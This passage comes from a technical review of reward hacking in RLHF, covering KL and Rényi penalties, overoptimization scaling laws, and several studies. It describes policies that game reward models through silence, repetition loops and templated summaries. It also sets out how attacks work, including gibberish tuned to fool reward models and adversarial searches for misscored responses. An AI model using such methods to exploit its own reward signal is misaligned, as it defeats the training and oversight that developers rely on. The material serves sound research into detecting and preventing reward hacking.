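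The agents allowed 20 nats of divergence learned to say nothing. When the teacher sent an empty line, the student replied with one too, which the classifier rated as neutral, at 0.5. Empty exchanges use few tokens, so many more of them fit into an episode. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more. Most of the divergence came from the first few responses, after which the untrained Mixtral also predicted continued silence. The 10-nat limit was too small for the whole strategy, so the agents under it were silent only part of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained Mixtral's teaching to that of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time, and to that of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time.

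Retraining with 512-token episodes and the same total budget halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty responses stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. To a developer who tracked only the divergence per token, the policy would have seemed to move closer to the base policy.

If an agent can stay silent for a whole episode within the 10-nat limit, Mixtral must do the same in at least one of about 22,000 episodes when it plays the teacher. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives a student empty replies. Their doubt is a guess about the training data, and the 10-nat agents were not completely silent. Still, it fits the theorem, in which an imitator assigns too much probability to simple behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

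The experiment does not test an important step of the theorem. According to the theorem, near-optimal policies are easy to reach because a short program can find them, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. The reward was also crude, since a sentiment rating of someone else's replies is much less sensible than a score learned from human preferences.

### An imitator that asks for help

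Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base policy, which imitates trusted people, so that it never gives an action more probability than they would. The policy keeps every hypothesis about their behavior that is still reasonably probable, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. Suppose two hypotheses remain, one giving 0.9 to "left" and 0.1 to "right", the other giving 0.6 and 0.4. The policy then chooses left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.1, and with the remaining probability of 0.3 it asks a person what to do.

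If the imitator's remaining hypotheses include the true description of the people, which holds with high probability when the threshold for keeping hypotheses is low enough, then any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the people. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the people would never take, so a policy with a finite budget can never take it. The worst exploits, which were merely rare in the earlier sections, would therefore require infinite KL divergence. The imitator also asks for help less often over time, since the sum over all time of the cube of its probability of asking is finite.

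No one knows how to compute this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might miss an important hypothesis. They also accept that the method would limit what an AI could achieve.

One LessWrong commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* thought this limit too severe, because people can sensibly reward an AI for winning a chess game or curing malaria even if it does so by steps no person would take. Judgements of outcomes may therefore generalize further than imitation of behaviour. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) take a different approach that keeps the reward. Their Bayesian agent assigns some probability to very large negative rewards, although actual rewards lie between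 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, it becomes averse to new schemes because they could lower its reward far more than they could raise it.

### When a cheap exploit makes a heavy tail

These cases weaken the claim that exploits are too improbable to matter, which rests largely on strings found by a search that ignored likelihood. The claim is true of those strings, but it doesn't apply to outputs such as silence, which stayed within 20 nats for a whole episode, or a loop, which took a similar number.

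An exploit that is easy to produce makes the error heavy-tailed only if the error also grows faster than the difficulty of producing the exploit. A bare opener cannot meet this condition, because its reward cannot exceed 1 and it scores no higher than a correct answer.

Loops could come closer to a heavy tail, since a policy can always add another copy of the repeated text. If each extra copy adds r points to the score and b nats to the KL divergence, the tail is exponential, as it is for gibberish whose score and KL divergence both grow with its length. Longer loops then keep improving the training objective whenever β is below r/b. In the worked example b was 0.1, so if the reward model added 0.1 points per copy, longer loops would keep improving the objective at any β below 1.

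Measurements by Xu and colleagues suggest that b stays above zero, because token probabilities level off below 1. If they instead approached 1, and the nth copy lowered the log-probability of the text by only 1/n nats, the total reduction would grow like the logarithm of the length, and a score proportional to length would have a power-law tail.

Developers can also train a model against repetition. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model so that each token's probability falls by a constant factor with every further copy, and this reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting text. If the factor were one half and the training worked exactly, each token's negative log-probability would rise by 0.69 nats with every copy. The total would grow with the square of the length, and would exceed 8,000 nats for the 50-copy loop. A score proportional to length would then have a tail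 as thin as a normal distribution's.

It is less clear how the score grows. In the teacher experiment, the rewards of separate replies add up, so the total keeps rising with the number of empty exchanges, while the loop becomes hardly any harder to produce. A standard reward model reads the finished response and returns one number, which need not keep rising with length. If it levels off after ten copies, the loop is still easy to produce but the error is limited, and whether it does damage depends on how high that limit is.

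## How high the worst inputs found so far score

Repetitive or empty answers can fit within a modest KL budget, but they do damage only if the reward model scores them far above ordinary answers. Researchers can partly measure this gap by scoring text that no ordinary policy would write. They can score every possible one-token answer, but they have to search among longer ones, and the best score they find is only a lower bound on the maximum.

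### Every possible one-token answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for the models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2, including word fragments in many languages, pieces of code, emoji and control markers. Nine of the models came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and the tenth was the leading model with two billion parameters.

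The table covers the tokens that the Llama and Gemma vocabularies share. Skewness, a measure of asymmetry, is 0 for a normal distribution and 2 for an exponential one.

| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | Mean score | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 27 | 1.9 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 27 | −9.3 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27 | −30.4 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
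| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 8 | −18.7 | 2.4 | 1.12 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 8 | 16.6 | 3.1 | 1.13 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 8 | −0.1 | 0.18 | 1.76 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 8 | −14.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 3 | −6.8 | 1.6 | 1.67 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 8 | 0.03 | below 0.04 | 1.06 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 2 | −5.3 | 1.4 | 1.46 |

The means are not very informative, because the preference formula doesn't fix the zero point. The standard deviations differ by a factor of about 100, so a two-point gap is trivial for one model and enormous for another. In all ten distributions, most tokens score low and a few score well above the rest.

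Christian and colleagues report individual scores for two of the models. GRM-Gemma2-2B gave "LOVE" about 4.6, 7 standard deviations above the model's mean, and its lowest score was −9.6. GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave "freedom" 3.4, 6.3 standard deviations above its mean, and gave a fragment of software-testing code −11.4. The highest of 128,000 to 256,000 draws would typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean for a normal distribution and between 11 and 12 for an exponential one. By this rough measure, the upper tail of scores for one-token answers is thicker than normal and thinner than exponential.

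Most of these high scores are also deserved. Eight of the ten models gave their highest score to some spelling of "love", which is a reasonable answer to the question. The clearest exception is GRM-Llama3-8B, which ranked the end-of-text token second and several programming identifiers in its top twenty. This error is mild because "LOVE" still scored higher, so a policy would gain no reward by switching away from it.

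The reward models made larger errors at the bottom of the ranking, where several scored words for minority groups among the worst answers. Optimizing for reward steers a policy away from those words, so these errors can bias what the policy writes, but they cannot produce catastrophic Goodhart.

Christian and colleagues also ranked the first tokens of Gemma language models' replies to the same prompt by probability. For all three sizes of the Gemma 2 chat model, the most likely token was "Love". Here the answers that the reward model scores highest are also among those the policy is most likely to give, so a few ordinary samples would come close to the maximum score. In this small case, it makes little difference whether we count all inputs or only the reachable ones.

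Reward models may give higher scores to likely text more generally. In eight of the ten models, more common English words tended to score higher on this prompt, and Christian and colleagues suspect that the reward models inherited this bias from the language models they were built on. If the bias also held for longer answers, some errors would be easier for a policy to reach than chance would suggest. But the evidence comes from single words, and a word's frequency in English is only a rough guide to its probability under a particular policy.

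The census cannot extend much beyond single tokens, because Gemma's vocabulary allows about 66 billion two-token answers and 17 quadrillion three-token answers. Christian and colleagues therefore switched to a gradient-guided search like the one Kwa and colleagues used. The best answer it found for GRM-Gemma2-2B with two or three tokens was a sensible word next to the markup for bold type. It scored 9.4, about twice as high as the best single token. The search reached 9.7 with a longer string and a prompt that no longer asked for one word. Most of the gain came from the first one or two extra tokens, but a local search can easily miss better strings.

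### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang and colleagues who study Rényi divergence) ran a much stronger search in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that a reward model would score highly, but altered each response before the reward model saw it.

The alteration replaces every token with another according to a fixed table. Whenever the language model writes "the", for instance, the reward model receives the same unrelated fragment, perhaps part of a Turkish word or a piece of code. A fluent paragraph therefore becomes nonsense in which the fragments that replace common words keep recurring. Training changes which words the language model writes, and so which patterns of nonsense the reward model receives. Without the table, the same training would start from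 readable text and might never produce anything else.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues tried two tables. In the first, a Qwen-family model wrote the response, and they looked up its token numbers in a Llama reward model's vocabulary, where the same numbers stand for different text. In the second, the language model and the reward model shared a vocabulary, and they reassigned its ordinary tokens by a random shuffle.

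The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), sampled eight responses to each prompt and made those that scored above the group's average more likely. GRPO needs only the scores, so the attack works without access to the reward model's internals. Zhang, Huo and colleagues set β to zero, so nothing kept the language model near its starting point. They trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, allowed up to 2,048 tokens per response, and tested on 100 other prompts with eight responses each.

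The main target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2. The researchers repeated the attack on a sister model built on Qwen. For comparison, they also scored one GPT-5 answer per prompt and strings of 2,048 uniformly random tokens. Each percentage is the share of responses that scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Responses | Llama reward model, mean | Above GPT-5 | Qwen reward model, mean | Above GPT-5 |
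|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | | +8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Trained gibberish, other model's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Trained gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The responses with these scores were repeated fragments from several languages, mixed with code identifiers and punctuation. One was a response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The Llama reward model gave this response 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63.

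With the shuffled vocabulary, 743 of 800 responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer on the Qwen reward model. Of the 57 that did not, 48 came from six prompts on which all eight responses failed. The success rate depends on how well GPT-5's single answer to each prompt scored, so the gap between the mean scores is a better measure of the error. For the stronger attack on each model, this gap is about 26 points for Llama and about 9 for Qwen.

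Random strings score badly, so uniform sampling misses these errors too. Even the best of eight random strings averaged −2.33 on the Llama model, far below GPT-5's answers, probably because random strings have almost no pattern. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, only about one in 60 random 2,048-token strings would contain the same token twice in a row, whereas the gibberish from training repeats itself constantly. Kwa and colleagues' test on random strings had the same limitation.

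Reward model scores for gibberish also vary widely with how the gibberish is generated, so a claim about them means little unless it specifies the method. Before any training, the responses altered by the shuffle averaged −18.15 on the Llama reward model, well below the random strings, but nine of the 800 beat GPT-5's answer. Training then raised the average by about 62 points.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues also tested how the score depends on length, using the attack through another model's vocabulary. They cut the Llama model's high-scoring responses short at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the shortened versions. The shortest versions had negative average scores. At longer lengths, the average moved up and down at modest positive values, staying below the average for GPT-5's answers at every length up to 1,792 tokens. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, it jumped from about 7 to more than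 30.

They conclude that the reward depends on the length of the sequence. The ending may matter as well. A reward model of the standard design reads its score from the last position, and training rewarded only finished responses, so it could have optimized the final stretch without making a truncated version score well. Scoring the last 256 tokens alone would separate the two explanations. Either way, the jump rules out a fixed increase in score for each extra token of gibberish. It may also partly explain why the gradient search by Kwa and colleagues found only modest scores, since that search used strings of 133 tokens, although it attacked a different reward model.

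### A high maximum and a heavy tail

These scores are large errors, but they don't show that the reward model's error has a heavy tail. To show that, we would need to know what share of inputs reach each score and how likely the base policy is to write them. Zhang, Huo and colleagues report averages of the lowest, mean and highest scores for the trained attacker, but no probabilities under a base policy. In their strongest attack, the eight responses to each prompt differed by less than two points on average. The attacker had evidently settled on one kind of text, so its scores don't show how many other kinds score 20 or 30.

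The earlier condition for an exploit to dominate the optimal policy, L < g²/(2σ²), gives some idea of how likely this text would have to be to dominate. Suppose the base policy's answers score the same on average as GPT-5's, so that the strongest gibberish scores g = 26.3 points above them. Zhang, Huo and colleagues do not report σ, the standard deviation of scores for ordinary responses to a single prompt, so the table tries three values.

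| Standard deviation of ordinary scores | Largest L that still allows dominance | Per token, over 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 346 nats | 0.17 nats |
| 2 points | 86 nats | 0.04 nats |
| 5 points | 14 nats | 0.007 nats |

A string of random tokens from the Llama vocabulary has a surprisal of nearly 12 nats per token, or about 24,000 nats in all, which is far too high. The illustrative 50-copy loop in the previous section came to about 0.03 nats per token, which would be low enough if σ were 2 or less. The gibberish lies somewhere in between. Its repetition makes later tokens more predictable, but its mix of languages and code is improbable under a chat model. If the base policy's answers score lower than GPT-5's, as they may, g is larger and the limits rise.

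Counting a million equally likely variants of the gibberish as one group would lower L by 13.8 nats. This reduction matters if σ is 5 but hardly at all if σ is 1.

As with the responses that Pathmanathan and Huang found, the remedy is to compute each response's log-probability under an ordinary chat model, here using the text as the reward model received it. The attacker's average score rose from −18 to +44 during training, so responses from intermediate stages would supply points between those levels. If a response has probability q under the base policy and scores above x, that policy exceeds x with probability at least q, so C(x) is at most −ln q.

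If the ratio of these costs to the scores fell as the scores rose, that would suggest a heavy tail over the range the search covered. A rising ratio would be weaker evidence of a light tail, because the search might have missed easier strings with the same scores.

In the one-token census, researchers could calculate the distribution of scores under the policy exactly, because they have the score of every possible answer and a language model gives the probability of each as the complete reply. Christian and colleagues published both rankings but did not combine them.

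### Rewards with heavy tails by design

None of these studies found a natural reward that clearly had a heavy tail under a base policy, so Zhang and colleagues built a heavy-tailed one to test their remedy. They compared the usual KL penalty with penalties on Rényi divergence of several orders α, where order 1 is KL divergence and higher orders penalize large probability ratios more.

If a policy raises an exploit's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred and otherwise behaves like the base policy, the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats. The Rényi divergence is about 4.6 nats at order 2 and 7.7 nats at order 4. With β = 1, the penalty in points equals the divergence in nats.

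Zhang and colleagues show that, under a Rényi limit of order 2, the optimal policy drops every response that scores below some threshold and multiplies the base probability of each other response by the amount its score exceeds the threshold, rather than by exp(U/β). The factor for a response 20 points above the threshold is 20 times as large as the factor for a response one point above it. With an exponential factor and β = 1, it would be about 180 million times as large.

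In the worked example from earlier, ordinary scores had a standard deviation of 1, and an exploit scored 20 above their average with L = 30. Under a KL limit of 4.4 nats, the optimal policy produces the exploit in about 13% of responses. If the same limit applies to order-2 Rényi divergence instead, the optimal policy produces the exploit about twice in ten billion responses and still raises the average score by 2.7 points, compared with 3.0 for a KL-limited policy that has no exploit available.

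Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO for up to 1,500 steps, with a reward model of half a billion parameters. They kept β at 1, varied α from 1 to 10, and set the exponent κ of the power transformation to 1 (no change), 6, 8 or 10. With κ = 8, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004, 2 becomes 256 and 3 becomes 6,561, so training responds almost entirely to extreme scores. They estimated true utility with a larger reward model that was not used in training.

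With the KL penalty and κ above 1, the training reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, but the larger model's score rose and then collapsed. With orders from 2 to 10, the larger model's score usually rose and then levelled off. This predicted difference appeared across several values of κ.

Rényi divergence never falls as its order increases, so the same β is a stricter penalty at higher orders. This makes it harder to credit the result to the tails. The Rényi runs may have avoided the collapse because they stayed closer to the base policy, and a KL run with a larger β might have avoided it too. A fairer comparison would tune β separately for each penalty until the policies earned the same training reward.

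The training algorithm also removes much of the theoretical danger of a heavy tail. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. With four responses per prompt, as in these runs, no normalized score can exceed about 1.7, so when the other three rewards are near zero, a reward of 6,561 has the same effect as a reward of 100. The power transformation can still change training, because it lets the most extreme response in each group dominate the comparison. But the catastrophic Goodhart theorem depends on the absolute size of rare rewards, which normalization discards.

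To check that the transformation had made the tails heavier, Zhang and colleagues computed the average of e^(tr) over the rewards r, which is sensitive to very high rewards when t is positive and to very low ones when t is negative. They report results for t = −0.4, where the average rose from 1.80 to about 5.8 million with κ = 8. This demonstrates a heavy lower tail, but the theorem concerns the upper tail. Their figures for the untransformed rewards are also consistent with each other only if nearly all of those rewards were close to −1.5, in which case the transformed rewards would be almost entirely negative. Training on such rewards mostly teaches a policy to avoid very low scores, which is a different problem from seeking rare, very high ones.

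A second construction added heavy-tailed random noise to each reward. The larger model's score again rose and levelled off, but the description of these runs lists only orders from 2 to 10, so they include no KL run for comparison. Because the noise averages zero for every response, no response is reliably overrated, and a policy cannot learn to exploit the noise. The experiment therefore tests whether training still works with noisy rewards, not whether it resists exploits, which are reward errors that repeat.

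### The gibberish attack with a penalty

In the experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues adapted this gibberish attack to test whether heavy tails would arise without any transformation. They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to attack the same Llama reward model, using Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

Zhang and colleagues describe the result under the KL penalty as a heavy tail caused by the reward model's own weaknesses. Their evidence is that the average of e^(tr) grew faster with t than it would for a normal distribution. The order-4 penalty reduced this excess the most. But the average is finite in any finite sample, so the faster growth shows only that the sample contained some unusually high scores.

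The rewards also came from the attacker in training, whereas the theorem concerns the base policy. Reinforcement learning can produce such a sample. If the attacker has found high-scoring patterns for only some prompts so far, its rewards will fall into a low group and a high group, whatever tail they had at the start.

The second reward model scored the gibberish as decoded text, without the question. Its score rose and then fell under the KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under the Rényi penalties. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the Rényi penalties keep the target reward in line with quality. However, the decoded text is likely to be nonsense under every penalty, because it comes from the wrong vocabulary. If so, a rising score from the second model would show that both reward models give higher scores to some nonsense, not that the responses improved.

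The more secure finding is that the Rényi penalty held down extreme scores even when an attacker was looking for them. It is unclear whether the penalty would also work against the highest-scoring gibberish. Zhang and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens, while the responses that Zhang, Huo and colleagues truncated scored above GPT-5's average only beyond 1,792 tokens. The two attacks may therefore exploit different weaknesses of the same reward model.

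## Whether training finds these inputs

The attack that produced the highest-scoring gibberish substituted tokens and had no KL penalty. In ordinary RLHF, the policy starts with fluent text and can move away from it only through responses it samples. Researchers have recorded the results of such runs since at least 2020, and they usually find bad text that a person can still read.

### Overoptimized summaries

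*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives an early, detailed record of RLHF training. The OpenAI team trained language models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update, with a KL penalty towards a supervised starting model. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger.

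"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" tested how far a reward model could be optimized by training a series of policies, with different KL penalty weights, against an earlier version of the model. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, human preferences fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

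The paper's appendix contains samples from a policy whose KL divergence had reached 250. Almost all follow one template. The summaries of a post about a broken fridge and a post about taking up gymnastics both contain the misspelling "postponees", three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting", a complaint full of swear words and a closing plea. Stiennon and colleagues call the summaries long, low-quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but note that they still give the rough gist of each post.

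If the divergence is in nats and the summaries are about 48 tokens long, 250 nats is about 5.2 nats per token, roughly half the rate of the string that Kwa and colleagues found by gradient search. A KL penalty keeps a policy close to its starting point only if its weight is large enough, and some weights in this series were too small. Like the stock openers, the template suits almost any prompt. The gist may have survived because the reward model still rewarded it, or because nothing in training discouraged it.

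The reward model also made a milder error on ordinary text. When people edited a summary to improve it and made it shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The policies learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for length reduced people's preference for them over the reference summaries by about 5%. Long summaries are common under the base policy, so a modest sample of responses would have been enough to find this error.

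### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

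They optimized in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n selection. For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing from 1,000 responses gives 5.9 nats, and choosing from 60,000, their largest n, gives 10.0. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·ln d)

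The constants a and b differ between the two methods, and scores are set so that the initial policy averages zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results at 10 nats. They warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Under these formulas, true reward with best-of-n sampling peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the initial policy's level at four times the peak's KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to that level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Larger proxy models have a smaller b, so true reward peaks at a larger d.

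The KL divergence at which true reward starts to fall depends on the optimization method. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for both the improvement and the decline in true reward. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without raising the proxy or the true score. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing amounts of optimization across methods. The two methods look much more alike when true reward is plotted against the proxy score.

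Best-of-n selection picks readable responses, even when they are wrong. One question in the paper asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores on a single question don't follow the average curve, but the tornado answer is a typical small exploit. It is fluent but wrong, the 12-million-parameter reward model overrates it, and selection finds it with only 3.6 nats of divergence.

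In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but the gold score did not measurably improve. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs, though they caution that the finding may be sensitive to training settings. The curves from those runs are limited evidence about penalized training, but the result suggests that a penalty changes where training stops more than which errors the policy reaches on the way.

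Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Their policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. In its review, FAR AI had predicted that a more capable main system would be more likely to exploit its helper. Two sizes of an old model are a weak test of that prediction, and Gao and colleagues expect that policies able to manipulate the proxy deliberately could break their trends.

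Part of the gap between the two scores can arise without unusual inputs. If utility and error were independent and both normal, true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall, as in the earlier example where a fifth of the gain was real. But true reward did fall, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the policy moving away from the kind of text the proxy was trained on. They give the example of a reward model that learns from ordinary responses that longer answers are better, then keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

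Retraining the reward model on fresh data can postpone the decline. If developers retrain it k times at equal distances, the constants a and b stay the same, and the distances add up, the gold score becomes d · (a − b·ln d + b·ln k). The peak then moves to k times the distance, which is k² times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues derived this formula as a rough guide and did not test it, and they expect it to break down when the distance between retrainings becomes very small.

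### Later work on the curve

True reward can rise and then fall even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. Using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true reward, it found that the formula for how true reward changes in reinforcement learning also fits these methods. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, although a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence fitted about equally well. Models with less capacity or a smaller KL budget also relied more on simple features such as length. A decline in true reward is weak evidence that a policy has found a rare input with an enormous score, because a similar decline occurs when there is no reward model to exploit.

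Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They treat each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution of true reward with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. If the data contain M comparisons and the policy has a KL budget of K nats, the average true reward can rise by at most

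σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The first term in the minimum comes from the KL budget, as in the earlier comparison between exploits and ordinary responses. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give the policy no information about any others. With 300,000 comparisons, the data can support about 13.3 nats of useful divergence if p = 1 and about 6.4 nats if p = 0.001. Doubling the number of comparisons adds at most 0.7 nats.

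To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A curve with the predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, both for best-of-n selection and for a policy reweighted towards higher scores.

The theory fits ordinary responses well, but its assumptions exclude the inputs that the catastrophic Goodhart theorems are about. It assumes that a response outside the data is as good on average as any other, whereas gibberish is much worse. It also assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside them, although a neural network generalizes. The bound is still useful for judging the overoptimized summaries: Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons in total, which by this formula support at most about 12 nats of useful movement,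 and their worst policy had moved 250 nats.

### Searching for bad responses and patching the reward model

An adversarial search that starts from a chat model and generates ordinary tokens resembles real training more closely than one that substitutes tokens. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) built such a search with reinforcement learning, then tested whether fixing the reward model errors it found changed later training.

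They begin with two reward models, the target and a second model that serves as a check. A response first has to score above the initial policy's average on the target. If it does, the attacking policy earns

target's score − λ · second model's score

where both models' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and λ is between 8 and 12. A response that fails the first condition earns a much lower reward. The search therefore looks for text on which the two models disagree, with the target approving and the second model strongly disapproving. The attacker started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its reward had no KL term.

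In a test with a gold model, the attack succeeded if the target scored a response above average while the gold model placed it among the worst few percent. The full method succeeded 93% of the time. Giving the two reward models equal weights reduced this to 16%, and without the condition on the target, the attack never succeeded.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models and had people and two language models judge the results. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's response higher than an ordinary one but the judge preferred the ordinary one. For comparison, they ran ordinary training against each reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best policy, and had the resulting responses judged in the same way.

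| Reward model | Source of responses | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | adversarial search | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Skywork, 27B | prolonged ordinary training | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | adversarial search | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | prolonged ordinary training | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Nemotron, 340B | adversarial search | 79% | 76% | 82% |
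| Nemotron, 340B | prolonged ordinary training | 18% | 23% | 19% |

The paper's introduction reports a success rate of over 80%, but four of the nine figures for adversarial search are lower. The lowest, 24%, comes from a language model judge, and Bukharin and colleagues warn that responses that mislead the reward model may also mislead such judges. People judged only 50 responses per method.

Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model to responses without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks on either Nemotron model did not transfer to the other.

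Prolonged ordinary training rarely produced such text. Bukharin and colleagues found that overoptimized policies often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. In the test with a gold model, only about 1% to 3% of the policies' responses met the strict standard for an attack. The search strongly rewards bad text, because lowering the second model's score by one standard deviation adds as much reward as raising the target's score by 8 to 12 standard deviations. Ordinary training lacks this reward, so it favours bad text only when that text scores higher than the good text it replaces.

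The retraining step gives better evidence about which inputs training can reach. Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of the attacker's responses with ordinary ones, labelled the ordinary response as better in every pair, and trained a new reward model on the original data plus these pairs. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process, and after two rounds the attack no longer succeeded.

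With human preference data, policies trained against the repaired reward models, without any adversary, stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional reward model. In the setup with a gold model, the peak score was only slightly higher, but scores fell much less afterwards. Accuracy on RewardBench was almost unchanged, at 84.0% against 83.3%. The procedure took 672 hours of GPU time, three times as much as ordinary RLHF.

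This intervention supports the view that adversarial search finds errors that matter for training, since fixing errors that ordinary policies could never get near should not have delayed the decline. But some of the benefit may come from teaching the reward model that unusual text is bad, and not from removing particular exploits. A competing method uses no search and instead adds comparisons between a response to the prompt and a response to an unrelated prompt. Bukharin and colleagues found it a strong baseline, though training was less stable than with their own method. They also found that adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, possibly because the attacker's responses were too similar.

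A more direct test would be to check the logs of the unrepaired run for the same patterns. If missing punctuation or repeated prompts became more common just before true reward fell, the search would have found the errors that training was exploiting. The formatting quirks that Bukharin and colleagues describe suggest that the errors found by the search only partly overlap with those exploited in training.

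Pathmanathan and Huang also retrained reward models on misscored responses found with the decoding method from the earlier section. They started from the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model was most confidently correct, generated variants that it misscored, and added these to the training data, which grew by about 10%. On test responses rewritten with padding, repetition or misspellings, the retrained models lost less accuracy on average than the originals. They did slightly worse than the originals when harmful words were put in capital letters. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With only 512 test pairs, these drops could be due to chance.

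Their later training runs are weaker evidence about whether training reaches these inputs, because the optimization was light. Best-of-16 selection moves a policy only 1.8 nats, and they stopped PPO early. Policies optimized against the retrained model wrote less harmful responses that were about as readable as before, but neither method optimized far enough to show whether the repair postpones a decline.

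### Steering training away from sharp peaks

Besides repairing the reward model, developers can protect a training run by changing how the policy learns. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose that policies often exploit a reward model at sharp peaks, where a small change in the response causes a large change in the score.

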